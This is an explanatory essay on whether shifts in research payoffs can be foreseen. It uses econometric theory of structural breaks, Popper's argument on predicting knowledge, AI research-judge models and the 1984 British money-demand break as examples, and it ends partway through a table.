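# Whether shifts in research payoffs can be foreseen rather than only detected afterward

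## What is a shift in research payoffs, and what counts as foreseeing one?

Researchers and funders have to choose projects before they know the results. They rely partly on experience of what has worked, and that experience can go out of date. In the best-known case in machine learning, Transformers, a 2017 design that processes a whole passage at once, displaced recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Skill at improving recurrent networks lost much of its value within a few years. Could anyone have foreseen such a change, or do researchers recognise it only after the results have changed?

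A *research payoff* is what a research direction yields per unit of effort, such as solved problems or gains on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods). A *research judge* is a person or model that predicts, before anyone does the work, which research will have a high payoff. Grant reviewers are research judges, and a language model can be one too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 6,000 pairs of past ideas to predict which of two new ideas would win on more benchmarks. They did so because many promising ideas fail, finding out which ones takes labour and computing time, and even a moderately good guess helps a laboratory decide what to run first.

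Most of the theory about forecasting in a changing world comes from econometrics, the statistical study of economic data. A *structural break* is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so that relations fitted to the past stop holding. *Modelling our Changing World* (Castle and Hendry, 2019), a book for general readers, describes several forms: the average of a quantity may move, its spread may widen, or the link between two quantities may strengthen or weaken. A move in the average is called a *location shift*. The book illustrates one with a series that fluctuates around 0 until some date and around 2 afterward. Anyone who keeps forecasting 0 after that date will be badly wrong, and in the same direction every time.

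The *forecast origin* is the date on which a forecast is made. To exclude hindsight, the forecaster may use no information from after that date. A judge with a forecast origin in 2016, for example, could not have read the 2017 Transformer paper, however obvious a signal it looks now. For a language model, the relevant date is the *knowledge cutoff*, after which it has seen no training data. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their model only on pairs of ideas in which at least one appeared after the model's cutoff of June 1, 2024.

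### A judge raised on recurrent networks

In an invented example, a judge has learned from several years of results on a benchmark. Projects that improved recurrent networks gained 2.0 points on average, while projects on other designs gained about 1.1. Every project takes the same effort, so points gained can stand for payoff. The judge has also learned what separates a good recurrent project from a weak one. Then the average gain from recurrent work falls to 0.5, and the judge has to rank seven proposals without any data on the fall. The error for each proposal is its actual gain minus its predicted gain.

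| Project | Predicted gain | Gain had nothing changed | Error | Gain after the shift | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent A | 2.4 | 2.7 | +0.3 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Recurrent B | 2.2 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| Recurrent C | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Recurrent D | 1.8 | 2.1 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Recurrent E | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| Other F | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
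| Other G | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

After the shift, all five errors on recurrent projects are negative. They average −1.5, which is exactly how much the average payoff changed. Without the shift, some errors would have been positive and some negative, and they would have averaged zero.

The algebra behind this is short. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, start from a process which, with a single explanatory feature, reads

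payoff = θ + β(z − κ) + ε.

Here θ is the long-run average payoff, z is the feature (such as the strength of the project plan), κ is the average value of z, β is the weight on z, and ε is noise with an average of zero. If θ moves to a new value θ*, the forecaster's average error becomes θ* − θ, which is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 in the example, and it stays there until the forecaster revises the estimate of θ, even if the forecaster knew the old process perfectly. If β and κ change while θ stays the same, the errors grow but still average zero, so these econometricians treat location shifts as the main source of lasting forecast failure. They add that in practice a shift seldom shows up in the data as a clean step, because its effects take time to appear in full.

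A judge that ranks projects still orders the recurrent projects in the table perfectly after the shift, but it gets every comparison between a recurrent project and one of the others wrong. Those comparisons make up 10 of the 21 possible pairs, so the judge gets 11 right, about as many as guessing would. A test made up only of recurrent pairs would still give it a perfect score. By contrast, a change in β leaves the average error at zero but can scramble the order within a direction, so it is a greater risk for a ranking judge than for a forecaster of averages.

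### Foresight, detection and tracking

*Foresight* is a correct warning given before the shift begins. *Detection* is recognizing a shift from data produced after it began. *Tracking* is forecasting the rest of a shift already under way. Suppose the fall from 2.0 to 0.5 takes a year, and a project needs six months to produce a result.

| Month | What happens | What a correct call at this point counts as |
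|---|---|---|
| −6 | Payoffs still look normal | Foresight, six months before the start |
| 0 | The average gain begins to fall | The boundary: foresight is no longer possible |
| 3 | The gain is falling, but no affected project has finished | Very early detection, from signs other than finished results |
| 6 | The first affected project disappoints | A suspicion, since one bad result may be chance |
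| 8 | A third result in a row falls short | Detection, eight months after the start |
| 8 to 12 | The gain goes on falling | Tracking, if the call concerns where the fall will end |
| 12 | The gain settles at 0.5 | Late detection; there is nothing left to track |

Past payoffs usually show little sign of a shift that has not begun, so foreseeing one requires other information. In *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011) distinguish *regular information*, the variables that explain ordinary variation while the process stays the same, from *break information*, which explains why the process changes. Break information consists of facts from outside the usual variables, such as a new law or technology.

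Detection needs only forecast errors, and it can be fast. In *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (2026), Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat a run of growing errors with the same sign as evidence of an unexpected shift. A single large error might be a one-off or a mismeasurement, but a second usually shows what kind of change has occurred. They simulated a series with a sudden change in its growth rate. When the change was at least four times the size of the ordinary noise, their test flagged the first observation after the break more than 90 percent of the time. For a change twice the size of the noise, it reached a similar rate by the second observation. Research is harder to monitor this way than the monthly inflation figures to which they applied the method, because its results arrive irregularly and months after the decisions they bear on, and many failures are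 never published.

Forecasters often fail to adjust to shifts they could already have detected. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Castle and Hendry describe how Britain's official fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, kept predicting that productivity would return to its pre-2008 growth rate long after that growth had stopped. Plotted together, the successive forecasts all diverge from the actual line in the same direction. A method that re-estimated the trend from recent data alone cut the typical error from 3.63 to 1.21 without foreseeing the shift. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 3.4 percent for the end of 2022, but the outcome was 9.2 percent. *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) attributes part of the miss to shocks nobody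 could have predicted and part to slow reactions once the errors had begun to accumulate.

Quick correction helps the next forecast but not the one already made. Castle and Hendry concede in *Seeing into the Future* that no known method protects a forecast against a shift that comes after it. A laboratory that committed three years of work at month −1 therefore gains little from detecting the shift at month 8. In their 2016 overview, Castle, Clements and Hendry are lukewarm about tracking, a middle course, because the forecaster has to assume a shape for the rest of the change and because, after a location shift, the result is not much better than simple, fast correction.

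### What a forecast can get right

"Recurrent networks are finished" could mean several things, because a forecast can address whether a shift will come, which way it will go, when it will happen, and how large it will be. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry expect wide margins of error on all four in economics, but a forecast can be right about some and wrong about others. In their comparison, seismologists are getting better at estimating how strong an earthquake will be, while its date remains very uncertain.

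Which part of a forecast matters depends on the decision. In the invented case, a fall in the average recurrent gain from 2.0 to 1.5 would still leave most recurrent projects ahead of the alternatives at 1.1, but a fall to 0.5 would reverse the order. Someone who foresaw only the direction of the change would therefore not know whether to switch. Even with the size right, a date that was wrong by five years might lead them to abandon recurrent networks during their best period. A warning with no date can never turn out false, so it is hard to credit as foresight when the shift happens.

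*Lead time* is the interval between a warning and a later event, which always has to be specified. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, a United Nations body, counts a June rainfall forecast issued in April as having a lead time of two months. For a shift in research payoffs, the event could be the start of the shift, the first published result or the point when most of the field has moved over, and these may be years apart.

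Three more measures describe a whole set of warnings. Suppose that in January a *screen*, meaning a fixed rule that flags research topics as likely to surge, flags four of ten topics. Over the next two years the payoff doubles in three of the ten, including two that the screen had flagged.

- The *base rate* is the share of all candidates for which the event happens: 3 of 10, or 30 percent.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged candidates for which it happens: 2 of 4, or 50 percent.
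- *Recall* is the share of events that the screen flagged beforehand: 2 of 3, or 67 percent.

Precision means little without the base rate, because flagging topics at random would be right 30 percent of the time on average. Recall is easy to inflate, since flagging all ten topics would catch every shift. If the two successes came 6 and 12 months after the flag, the average lead time is 9 months, but it drops to 6 if the missed topic counts as zero.

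Tornado warnings show how much that last choice can matter. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, sorted American tornadoes by when the warning came. In 2016 the Weather Service warned of 50 percent before they formed and 14 percent while they were already on the ground; the other 36 percent never got a warning. Until October 2007 the official recall figure counted late warnings as successes, which would raise the 2016 figure from 50 percent to 64. Brooks and Correia point out that under this rule a service that spotted every tornado after it had formed, and none before, would score 100 percent. The official lead time was also misleading. It rose for years because more tornadoes got an advance warning, while the average notice for those tornadoes stayed close to 18.8 minutes.

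The later rule can also mislead, because it averages lead time over every minute of a tornado's life. A warning issued at the moment an hour-long tornado touches down, and kept in force throughout, gets a lead time of thirty minutes. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, judged the definition of lead time given to the public inaccurate. Claims to have foreseen a research shift can mislead in the same way, because a new method can take years to spread, and a prediction made after the shift has begun can still come well before it ends.

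### Payoff, popularity and citation

A direction can yield better results, attract more papers or collect more citations, and people often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

Wen and colleagues come closest to measuring payoff. They compare two ideas from the same paper on at least three benchmarks and record which wins on more of them. This still leaves out the size of the win and the effort each idea took.

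Paper counts measure popularity, which can move in the opposite direction to payoff. Suppose ten groups working in a new research direction each publish one paper reporting a gain of 3 points. Later, when the easy gains are gone, a hundred groups each publish one paper reporting a gain of half a point. The number of papers has risen tenfold, but the payoff per paper has fallen by five sixths. Researchers also change direction for reasons that have little to do with results, such as a new grant programme or a free dataset.

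Citations measure what other researchers build on or mention. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over all future years. Its judge, trained on 720,341 pairs of papers labelled by citation count, also predicted reviewers' scores and online attention well, so these signs of reception seem fairly well correlated. But they all reflect how a community received a paper, not whether its method worked better. Tong and colleagues call citations imperfect because some influential papers draw few at first. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) likewise uses citations as a "noisy but scalable proxy" for scholarly uptake.

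The three also shift at different times. Results usually come first, follow-up papers take months to write, and citations appear only once those papers are out. A judge that predicts a jump in citations a year ahead may do so after the payoff has already shifted.

### Judges that steer automated research

A reviewer with dated taste misjudges one proposal at a time, but a model can do more damage because researchers have begun to use research judges as reward models. A reward model scores another model's output during training and so shapes what that model produces. Tong and colleagues had a second model propose several follow-up ideas to a paper, used their judge to compare every pair of ideas, and rewarded each idea by its share of wins. They had other language models assess the resulting proposals and ran no experiments on them. Kale and colleagues train an idea generator on predicted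 citation impact. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes using judges trained on benchmark leaderboards to reward AI agents that do research.

In such a loop, a location shift would bias everything the generator learns to propose, and the bias would not always be visible. If the payoff of a favoured direction falls, the system keeps running projects there, and the resulting run of negative errors reveals the shift. But if the payoff of a neglected direction rises, the judge still ranks its projects low, so nobody runs them and there are no errors to detect. Only foresight could reveal that kind of shift, unless someone outside the loop tries the neglected direction or the system sets aside some effort for projects its judge ranks low.

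## What must hold before a shift can be forecast at all?

Some philosophers would call it impossible in principle to foresee shifts in research payoffs, because new methods cause many of them, and a new method is knowledge that no one can have before researchers discover it.

### The argument that nobody can predict new knowledge

Karl Popper gave this argument its best-known form in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. "Historicism" was his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to forecast the course of history from its laws or trends. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper reasons that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. McDonough's example is Malthus,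 who forecast mass starvation from the population trends and resources of his day but could not know what people would later learn about producing food. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper's argument against some critics but finds that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism.

Popper thought the premise about scientific knowledge "convincing in itself" but admitted that this was not a proof. In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre gives a reason for the premise, using a story he credits to Popper. Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and so invents the wheel. The prediction can then no longer come true. In general, nobody can state a prediction of a discovery that consists of a radically new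 concept without already having the concept. In *The Hard Problem of Future of Science*, the philosopher Veli Virmajoki applies the point to physics. Anyone who predicted general relativity in full detail in 1901 would have needed its field equations, which would have left nothing to formulate.

Having the concept may not be enough either. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023), a later essay by Virmajoki, describes someone who has a theory that implies a future discovery. If this person does not yet believe in the discovery, they also lack sufficient reason to believe the theory. The discovery would support the theory once it was made, but by then it would be too late to predict it. In 2016, for instance, a researcher could have described a translation system without recurrence, but could hardly have been sure that it would outperform recurrent ones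 before anyone had built it. This version of the argument is weaker than it seems, because belief comes in degrees. A researcher may have good reason to give an untested design a 30 percent chance of success, which is enough for a forecast.

The arguments rule out fully describing a discovery before anyone has made it, but a forecast of a payoff shift can leave that description out. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 96 out of 100, and successful projects have been adding 2 points each. Two more such projects would bring the score to 100, so the payoff of work on the benchmark must fall soon. Anyone can predict this without knowing what future papers will contain.

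Rises in a research direction's payoff are harder to forecast than falls, because a forecaster can name the direction that will gain only if it already exists in some form. In 2016, someone could have expected a known but neglected design to overtake recurrent networks. If nobody had yet conceived the winning design, a forecaster could have predicted only that something would overtake them. That would have been a reason to avoid a long commitment to recurrent networks, but it would not have helped anyone choose what to work on instead.

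Popper accepted part of this. McDonough notes that Popper qualified the argument as soon as he had stated it, allowing limited predictions such as an economist's forecast of what will follow under specified conditions. Virmajoki adds that nobody can predict whether expensive fusion experiments will lead to a commercial power plant, but physicists can expect the experiments to be good enough to help answer that question. A funder can use that forecast, although it concerns how informative the experiments will be, not how well fusion will perform.

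The philosopher Nicholas Rescher is more pessimistic, arguing that future knowledge is largely inscrutable to us, with facts about the past as the main exception. Forecasters can be more certain if they are vaguer, much as someone who guesses that a tree is 25 feet tall can be almost certain that it is between 15 and 35. But Rescher thinks the most important innovations tend to be the least predictable. If he is right, a forecaster's success at foreseeing small shifts in research payoffs is weak evidence that they would foresee a large one.

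Virmajoki also discusses a worry that goes back to Paul Feyerabend. Researchers judge whether a project is worth pursuing by the theories and standards of their time, but the project may overturn those standards, so that its worth becomes clear only afterward. Galileo's programme, for example, did not fit the accepted knowledge of his day. Machine learning has a milder version of the problem, since a judge that scores ideas on existing benchmarks misses improvements on tasks nobody measures yet. Fixing the measure of payoff in advance keeps the standard from changing, but a forecast may then come true for a benchmark that researchers have stopped caring about.

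Virmajoki proposes mapping several possible futures of science rather than trying to make predictions. In *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, Virmajoki (2023) argues that criteria for choosing research should be compared by how well they work across such scenarios. A laboratory could use these scenarios to find projects that would be worthwhile in most of the futures it can imagine. But without a probability for each future, it still would not know which shift to expect.

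### What simultaneous discovery adds

Discoveries also look less sudden than the wheel in the story, because different people often make the same one at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) gives some famous examples: Newton and Leibniz with calculus, Darwin and Wallace with evolution, and the several researchers who independently arrived at the periodic table or the conservation of energy.

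Kim and colleagues also show that a common measure, the disruption index, can hide simultaneous breakthroughs. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the older works in its reference list. If two papers report the same breakthrough, one cites the other, and later papers cite both, the index treats the cited paper as older work that the citing paper merely builds on. In the extreme case, that single citation moves the citing paper's score from 1 to −1. Kim and colleagues built a measure that draws on the whole citation network rather than only a paper's immediate neighbours. The ten papers on which it differed most from the index were all part of simultaneous breakthroughs.

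That result does not show how common simultaneous discovery is, because the ten papers were picked for this kind of disagreement, and such papers are the most likely to have a twin. Kim and colleagues also count cases in which one team split a single discovery across two papers, which involve no independent discovery.

Still, the famous cases of simultaneous discovery are evidence that breakthroughs have precursors. When two teams that know nothing of each other reach the same result, the most likely explanation is something they shared, such as a new instrument, a recent theorem or a problem everyone was stuck on. That shared factor existed before the discovery, so an observer could in principle have noticed it.

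Even so, the observer might not have been able to draw the right conclusion. Historians find these pairs by starting from discoveries that succeeded, and nobody has a matching list of ideas that had all their ingredients in place but went undiscovered. If the ingredients for twenty discoveries were available in some year and only two of the discoveries followed within a decade, their availability would be a poor warning sign, right one time in ten. The lead time may also be short, because the people best placed to see that an idea was ready to be discovered were often already working it out, perhaps months before they published.

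### Six conditions

In their 2011 chapter on forecasting breaks, Castle and colleagues list six conditions that must all hold before a break can be forecast. They illustrate them with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which followed an undersea earthquake off Sumatra. Each condition also has a counterpart in the move from recurrent networks to Transformers.

| Condition | The 2004 tsunami | Recurrent networks to Transformers |
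|---|---|---|
| 1. The break is predictable, because causes precede it | Stress built up in the sea floor before the earthquake | Attention, the mechanism at the core of the Transformer, had served for about three years as an addition to recurrent networks |
| 2. Relevant information exists | Nobody had any for the earthquake, but instruments can pick up the wave it sets off | Tests of how much of a system's success came from attention and how much from recurrence |
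| 3. The forecaster has it at the forecast origin | The Pacific had warning devices in 2004 and the Indian Ocean did not | An outsider can read a public preprint but not a company's internal results |
| 4. The forecasting model includes it | A model takes in the wave's origin, speed and force | The judge has to look at attention, and not only at what makes a recurrent project good |
| 5. There is a workable way to choose the model | The physics of waves settles it, as it could not have done a few centuries ago | Many candidate signals compete, and there are few past shifts to test them on |
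| 6. The forecast is accurate enough to use, and its margin of error is right | Forecasters can give the time and place of landfall within small intervals | The direction is right, and the date is close enough to change what a laboratory starts next |

The tsunami involved two events, an earthquake and a wave, and the wave was much easier to forecast. Geologists showed afterward that the stress near Sumatra had been measurable, but nobody could have used this to predict the earthquake at the time. Once the wave was moving, its arrival on distant coasts could be calculated from distance and speed. Research shifts are similar in that their spread is easier to forecast than their start. Transformers first succeeded in machine translation in 2017 and became competitive in image recognition about three years later. Someone who predicted in 2018 that they would spread to images would have foreseen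 the shift in image recognition about two years ahead, although the shift in translation had already happened.

Whether a shift can be predicted also depends on what the forecaster can observe. Castle and colleagues imagine a Maori standing on the shore of New Zealand in October 1769, shortly before Captain Cook's ship came into view. This person could not have predicted the ship's arrival and had no words for much of what was on board, such as cannons. An observer on the Moon with a good telescope could have predicted the arrival days ahead, unless a hidden rock had sunk the ship first. In research, the people with early information often work in a laboratory that has not yet published, so a shift that surprised the field may have been plain to a dozen people for half a year.

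The first condition is harder to meet in human affairs, because some causes are decisions that could have gone the other way. Risky mortgage lending and high levels of debt were visible before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. But the American authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail after arranging a merger for another, Bear Stearns, and Castle and colleagues doubt that anyone could have predicted choices like these. Other important facts, such as the size of the loans banks kept off their balance sheets, became known only later. The course of machine learning depends on similar choices. When a company releases a model's weights, thousands of outside researchers can suddenly do work they couldn't do before.

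Choosing the model is hard when there are many candidate signals. If a forecaster tests N irrelevant signals at significance level α, on average αN of them pass by luck, so 1,000 signals at the usual 5 percent level produce 50 false leads. Castle and colleagues recommend a level of 1/N or stricter, which leaves about one. They regard false leads as largely under control in economics, where data series are long. But passing a strict test takes strong evidence that a signal has accompanied past shifts, and any one research field has had few shifts.

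### How break information moves the average

The distinction between regular and break information makes these conditions more precise. Castle and colleagues write J for the regular information, which for a research judge would include the strength of the plan and the record of the team, and K for the break information. With the time subscripts left out, the expected payoff in the next period is

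h₀(J) + h₁(K).

h₀ is the stable relation that a judge can learn from past results. h₁ is zero in ordinary times and jumps to another value when a shift occurs. It adds the same amount whatever the regular information is, so it changes the intercept, the constant part of the forecast. In the invented case of the judge whose experience comes from recurrent networks, h₀ gives 2.0 points for an average recurrent project. At the shift, h₁ goes from 0 to −1.5, so the expected gain drops to 0.5 points.

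A forecaster working before the shift does not have K for the date in question, only some earlier information K′. The best available forecast is then

h₀(J) + E[h₁(K) | K′],

where E[ · | K′] means the average to expect given K′. Suppose K′ justifies a 40 percent chance of the shift. The expected change is 0.4 × (−1.5) = −0.6, and the forecast becomes 1.4. This would be correct on average over many such warnings, but it will be wrong this time, since the gain will end up near either 2.0 or 0.5. It also leaves the ranking as it was. Projects in other directions gain 1.1, and the forecast for recurrent work falls below that only if the chance of a shift exceeds 60 percent. If K′ has no bearing on the shift, the expected change is zero, and the forecaster who collected it predicts the same 2.0 as everyone else. Castle and colleagues call finding a useful K′ "a daunting, but not impossible task".

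More regular information cannot replace break information. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, prove that forecasters who lack some of the relevant variables make less accurate forecasts but are still right on average as long as the process stays the same. This applies, for example, to a judge who knows nothing of a team's record. The proof fails when the process shifts, because the forecaster averages over the old distribution while the results come from a new one. A judge without break information is therefore wrong on average, and more papers from before the shift would not help, however many there were.

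Information about a coming break might be found in whatever affects the payoff. Castle and colleagues adapt a maxim from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright: "breaks out" need "breaks in". This means that a lasting change in an output needs a lasting change in something that affects it. Suppose a payoff always equals half of some input. While the input fluctuates around 4, the payoff fluctuates around 2, and these ordinary fluctuations don't change its average. For the average payoff to drop to 0.5, the average input has to drop to 1. British demand for money, for example, shifted after a 1984 law had allowed banks to pay interest on more accounts.

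Hendry and Mizon reason that if shifts have sources, it cannot be logically impossible to foresee some of them. But a source helps only if it changes early enough before the shift or is easier to forecast than the shift itself. Oil prices, for example, matter a great deal for inflation, but economists find them at least as hard to forecast as inflation, so relying on them only replaces one unpredictable break with another.

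The maxim has an exception, because a gradual change can produce a jump if it crosses a threshold. Castle and colleagues use the example of a bank whose assets barely exceed its debts. A fall of around 5 percent in the value of the assets, not much larger than usual, can bankrupt it. Something similar happens with AI systems that work in many steps. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, if errors are independent and none can be repaired. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in about 60 percent of attempts. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see a sudden jump that they could have foreseen by tracking single steps. Castle and colleagues warn that such models can also predict too many breaks that never happen.

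### Three ways to be surprised

A large surprise does not always mean that the average has moved. Hendry and Mizon distinguish three kinds of unpredictability:

- *Intrinsic unpredictability* is variation that no available information can reduce, such as the roll of a fair die. In machine learning, the same training run with a different random starting point often gives a slightly different score.
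- *Instance unpredictability* comes from rare extreme outcomes. The forecaster may know how likely they are, but not when the next one will come or how big it will be. One project in several hundred might bring an enormous gain while the rest go on as before.
- *Extrinsic unpredictability* comes from unanticipated shifts in the distribution itself. A location shift that nobody saw coming belongs here.

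One astonishing result could be a rare extreme or the start of a shift, and, as with forecast errors, a second one usually shows which it is. By Chebyshev's inequality, an outcome at least ten standard deviations from the average has a probability of at most 1 in 100 for any distribution with finite variance. Two independent outcomes of that size in a row therefore have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. If astonishing results keep coming, the average has almost certainly changed.

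Whether a shift has occurred also depends on which quantity is measured. Suppose one project raises the record on a benchmark from 60 to 75, after which projects go back to adding 2 points each. The record has shifted permanently, but the expected payoff of a new project is still 2 points. Hendry and Mizon note that a one-off jump in the change of a variable causes a lasting shift in its level if nothing reverses it. One lucky project can therefore make a chart of record scores look like evidence of a shift in payoffs.

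Hendry and Mizon also distinguish explaining a shift from forecasting it. Once a shift has happened, a modeller can nearly always account for it, if only by adding a variable that marks its date. Many explanations of why Transformers succeeded may be correct in this sense, and they are easy to mistake for evidence that someone could have predicted that success. Testing this would require applying the same reasoning using only what was known in 2016, and checking whether it would also have picked out designs that later failed.

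### When past switches help to forecast the next

Castle and colleagues simulated two situations, one of which has recurring shifts. For that one, they generated series that move toward a higher level whenever the previous value passes a threshold, fitted a model of exactly that form, and compared its forecasts with those of two simple methods. One method estimated a fixed relation between each value and the one before, and the other repeated the last value. They varied the size of the shift from one to five standard deviations and its frequency from 1 to 20 percent of periods, for series of 100 and 1,000 observations, with 1,000 runs in all.

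Over ordinary periods, the threshold model matched its rivals only when shifts were moderate in size and fairly frequent. When shifts were small, or large but rare, the simple methods often did better. Castle and colleagues then looked only at forecasts made just before a shift. In those forecasts, the threshold model clearly beat both rivals at moderate settings, but it still lost when shifts were very large or very frequent. Longer series reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

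Even this modest success came under favourable conditions. The model had the correct form, and Castle and colleagues started its estimation from the true values and discarded runs in which the estimation failed to converge. A real forecaster also cannot choose to forecast only just before a shift, when the results were encouraging, and so faces the weaker average result over the whole period, which includes the false alarms.

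Past shifts therefore help with forecasting if they were numerous, moderate in size and followed the same rule. A series of 100 months with a shift in 5 percent of them contains five examples. A research field that changes its dominant method once a decade would need fifty years to supply as many, and the move to Transformers probably did not follow the same rule as earlier changes. Forecasters can sometimes borrow evidence from elsewhere. Econometricians who modelled the change in British money demand took their estimate of how quickly people adjust from earlier American data. A forecaster of research could similarly use the way a method spread through machine translation to predict its spread through image recognition.

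### When the shift is new

The other simulation has no earlier shift to learn from. Two quantities, y and z, each fluctuate around a stable average, 0 for y and 4 for z. The forecaster can see both. For 94 periods z has no influence on y at all. From period 95 onward, each value of y also includes the previous value of z:

y(t) = 0.8 y(t−1) + w·z(t−1) + noise,

where the weight w is 0 until period 94 and 1 from then on. The expected value of y rises from 0 to 4 in period 95, to 7.2 in period 96 and to 9.76 in period 97, on its way to a new average of 20. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the first step is already four times its usual size.

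Castle and colleagues compared seven forecasting methods over 1,000 runs. Six missed period 95 by about 4 points on average. The seventh avoided the miss, but no real forecaster could have used it, because it was a benchmark given both the date of the change and the new weight.

In period 95 the weight of z changed, not its level. The earlier data contained no trace of that change, even though z was observable throughout and period 95 depended on a value of z that the forecaster had already seen. A forecaster who had included z in the model from the start would have estimated its weight at about zero, which was correct for every period before 95. The maxim about breaks holds here too, except that the break occurred in the link between the two quantities rather than in the quantity the forecaster was watching.

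Including z did not help much afterward either. When Castle and colleagues re-estimated the model on all the data, the 94 old periods outweighed the few new ones, and the weight on z stayed close to zero. The estimated influence of the previous y rose from 0.8 toward 1 instead, so the model tracked the rise without attributing it to z. Estimating the weight on z from the new periods alone gave roughly the right answer after one observation, but took two or more when the shift was only one standard deviation. Adding the last error to the next forecast removed most of the bias one period after the break and required no knowledge of z.

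Knowing the date of a shift is not enough either. In another exercise, the average moved gradually to a new level. One forecaster knew exactly when the change began and what shape it would take, but had to estimate its size and speed. One step ahead, this forecaster had the same expected squared error as one who simply added the last error to the next forecast.

Machine learning offers a close parallel to this case. The amount of text on the internet grew visibly for years, but for much of that time it had little influence on which language methods worked best, because few of them could use so much. A judge that learned from results in those years would have been right to give it little weight. Then methods appeared that kept improving with more text, and the amount of text deserved more weight. A forecaster needed a reason to expect that change, which even an accurate chart of the amount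 of text could not provide.

Researchers can experiment in ways that economists cannot. An economist cannot try out a new banking law on a small copy of Britain, but a laboratory can train small versions of an untested method on increasing amounts of data and see whether the results improve. If they do, the laboratory has an estimate of the new weight before the change affects the rest of the field. This works only if someone thinks the method is worth testing and the estimate holds at full scale.

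### An open question

Castle and colleagues do not claim to have met their own conditions. They write that it "remains unknown as yet" whether breaks are predictable from the information available at the forecast origin, and they have no clear-cut example from economics of a break that anyone forecast before it occurred. They still think the attempt is worthwhile, and they cite volcanology as a precedent. Predicting eruptions was once left to fortune-tellers, but fifty years of research and measurement have made it a science that models underground activity, although its forecasts still have to be given as probabilities.

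## Have economists forecast breaks from announced policies or leading indicators?

In 1984, banks in Britain began to pay interest on accounts that had paid none. Economists had an unusually good chance to forecast the resulting break, because the cause was public and theory implied the direction of the effect. Econometricians have studied the case many times since, but their successful forecasts all start after the shift had begun.

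### Interest on British current accounts

The British statistic M1, or narrow money, counted cash and sight deposits, bank accounts that customers can draw on without notice. People who keep money in an account without interest give up the interest it would earn elsewhere, and the more they give up, the less they keep there. Econometricians measured this cost by the interest rate on three-month loans to local authorities. That measure stopped working in the third quarter of 1984 because sight deposits now earned interest too, so the cost had become the gap between the loan rate and the deposit rate.

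Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, show that a model fitted to earlier data forecast M1 far too low because it still used the whole market rate as the cost of holding money. Actual M1 soon left the 95 percent margin around the forecasts. They attribute the change to a "Banking Act of 1984". The name seems to be a mistake, since Parliament passed its Banking Acts of the period in 1979 and 1987, but the new account rates were public in any case.

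Anyone who knew of these rates could predict that people would hold more M1, and could roughly estimate the eventual increase. Suppose other safe investments pay 10 percent and sight deposits start to pay 7. The cost of holding money falls from 10 percent to 3, and a forecaster could use past behaviour to estimate how much more money people would hold at the lower cost. This assumes that people respond to interest rates as before. Castle and colleagues think they did, but Hasan (2009) finds in *Financial Innovations and the Interest Elasticity of Money Demand* that innovation and deregulation made British money demand more sensitive to interest rates. If so, a forecast based on the old sensitivity would have been too low even in the long run.

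Some savers also had a tax motive that could not be inferred from interest rates. Banks now had to report interest payments to the tax authorities, which threatened people who had never declared their interest. If they moved their savings into sight deposits, they could earn interest and still explain why they had declared none in earlier years, since those accounts had not paid any before. A forecaster probably could not have estimated the size of this effect in advance.

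### A learning curve from America

Speed was harder to predict than direction, because customers took time to find out about the new accounts. Econometricians represented this with a learning curve. In the *n*th quarter after the change, counting the first quarter as 1, the cost that influences people's behaviour is

cost = market rate − w × account rate, with w = 1 / (1 + exp(α − βn)).

The weight w rises from near 0 to 1 as people learn. It passes one half when n = α/β, and a larger β makes the rise steeper.

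Baba, Hendry and Starr (1992), in *The Demand for M1 in the U.S.A., 1960-1988*, had used this curve for several new American accounts and funds introduced between 1965 and 1983. They chose its parameters rather than estimating them, using values they called "plausible if ad hoc", α = 7.0 and β = 0.8, and assumed that people needed 20 quarters to respond fully. For Britain, Castle and colleagues later estimated α = 3.16 and β = 0.74. The table applies both curves to the example with rates of 10 and 7 percent.

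| Quarter after the change | Weight, American curve | Cost | Weight, British curve | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 10.0 | 8% | 9.4 |
| 4 | 2% | 9.8 | 45% | 6.8 |
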